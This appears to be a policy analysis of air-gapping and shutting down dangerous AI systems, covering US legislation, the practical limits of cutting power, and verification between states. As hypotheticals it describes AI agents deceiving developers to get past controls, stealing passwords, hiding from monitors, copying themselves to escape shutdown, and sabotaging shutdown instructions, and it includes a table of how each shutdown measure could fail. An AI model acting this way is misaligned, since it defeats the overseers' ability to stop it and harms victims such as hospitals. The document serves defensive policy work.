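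In Illinois, a developer might therefore not have to report that its agent got online and stole a hospital's passwords. The theft could be reportable if the agent had deceived the developer to get past the controls, but not if a contractor had left the connection on. An air-gap law should make developers report the connection itself, whether or not a model used it.

Fines under the state law are small for the largest companies. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, and penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

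Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a covered incident had occurred, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then verify this through an audit, data from the system, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It could also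 challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines would reach $2 million a day for breaking the act and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The threshold for these orders is much lower than the FRONTIER Act's. Unintended conduct by a model would be enough if it caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction would also be enough, even if nobody was hurt.

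The bill would probably not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, because it excludes structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million the year before. Read literally, the revenue requirement could exclude a new model until it had been on sale for a year, though the department could change the definition. The bill also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. That is far too long for an air gap, because an agent can exploit a wrong setting within minutes.

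The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he can reintroduce it as part of the new majority's leadership, since House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November.

An air-gap law could add a simpler penalty by suspending a site's permission to run covered models until it passes a new inspection. A developer racing its competitors may fear a delay of several weeks more than a fine. The regulator would also have to suspend any of the developer's other sites that had the same fault, or the developer could move the work to them.

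### Why officials could not quickly cut the power

A shutdown order works only if the company obeys it and still controls the system. Colgan and colleagues asked what American authorities could do when either condition fails, and listed the options from easiest to most drastic.

| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the agent | Developer or operator | It hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
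| Disconnect it and revoke its passwords | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
| Force others to cut its network links | Internet and data centre companies | They miss one route, or the legal powers don't fit |
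| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or it moves abroad |

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut off electricity to a dangerous AI system. American electricity rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial customer because of what its computers are doing to people elsewhere. Officials might eventually get a court order, but an AI agent could copy itself to another site while they waited.

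Even a lawful order might not turn the machines off. Colgan and colleagues report that on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connections in two recent events. The government sometimes relies on this equipment. In July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use backup generators during a heatwave to free electricity for residents' air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

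Some data centres now have their own power plants. Gas plants with 4.9 gigawatts of capacity were operating at American data centres by late 2026, and developers were building another 15.8 gigawatts, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants in US* (2026). To cut power to a site that doesn't use the grid at all, officials would have to stop its gas supply or get inside and turn off the generators.

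Inspectors would also have to find the building where the system is running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so an agent that only a few sites could have produced could be hosted at many smaller ones. A powerful system may run across several computers at once, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that there is no single plug to pull to shut it down.

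Colgan and colleagues are mainly concerned that the law could stop officials in crises that fall short of a threat to civilisation. In their example, a mid-sized firm retrains a licensed model for commercial hacking and runs it in a rented data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and the model's original developer has no way to switch it off. In a threat to civilisation, people might quickly disregard legal obstacles. And if an agent can copy itself faster than anyone can detect it, cutting the power at one site is unlikely to work anyway.

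An air gap would make most of these problems easier to solve. The regulator would already have the address, there would be no network links to cut, and an agent that couldn't copy itself elsewhere would still be there when the court order arrived. Backup generators would matter less, because an agent running on them could not reach outside victims. But the firm in the example would have had a commercial reason to keep its hacking agent online. A rule that covered only the original developer would not have applied to that firm, so the law needs to cover firms that modify models too.

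### Verification between states

If two governments agreed to air-gap their most dangerous models, each would want to check that the other had done so. Spy satellites and trade records could provide only some of the information they needed.

| Fact | From outside | With access |
|---|---|---|
| A large data centre exists | Satellite images of the building, cooling and power lines | Confirms what the building is for |
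| Its approximate size | Estimates from its power supply and heat | Count of the chips |
| Number of AI chips supplied | Makers' and distributors' records, if complete | Serial numbers checked against the records |
| No outside connection | Cannot be confirmed | Cables followed, ports sealed, machines opened |
| Which models it holds | Usually unknown | Files and running programs checked |
| What staff carry across the gap | Mostly unknown | Logs checked against drives and equipment |

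A connected data centre and an air-gapped one can look the same from space and use the same amount of electricity. A spy might find evidence of a secret link, but finding none would prove very little. An agreement on air-gapping therefore requires each country to let inspectors or monitoring equipment into its data centres. A ban on making new advanced chips would be easier to check, because chip factories are large, expensive and few. Barnett and colleagues think rival states could readily verify such a ban independently.

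They also rate how ready verification methods are. Tracking chip shipments and visiting data centres to count chips face no technological hurdles. Inspecting a developer's safety and security practices would take significant effort, and no working prototypes exist of chips that securely report their own location. Confirming that a site has declared all its chips is therefore easier than confirming that it has isolated them.

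Foreign inspectors would also make the spying problem worse. A country might accept tamper-resistant cameras on its cable entrances more readily than a rival's engineers beside its servers. Barnett and colleagues include both in their proposals for continuous monitoring. Cameras could not replace every visit, since someone has to check what is inside the machines and whether the cameras cover every entrance.

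Neither kind of checking works on small sites running downloaded models. A workstation that can run Mistral Large 4 fits beside a desk, so it would not show up in a satellite image. A right to enter buildings doesn't help an inspector who doesn't know which of millions of rooms to visit. Shipment records might reveal a buyer of thousands of AI chips, but they would be much less useful for finding one person with one machine.

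Governments could restrict or monitor ordinary computers, but Barnett and colleagues rate this as far from ready. In one of their plans, they hope to exempt consumer computers unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous work needs very little computing power. They consider securing models and limiting the release of open weights essential for most of the plans they studied. States could agree to do this for future models, but copies people have already downloaded would remain outside any inspection system.
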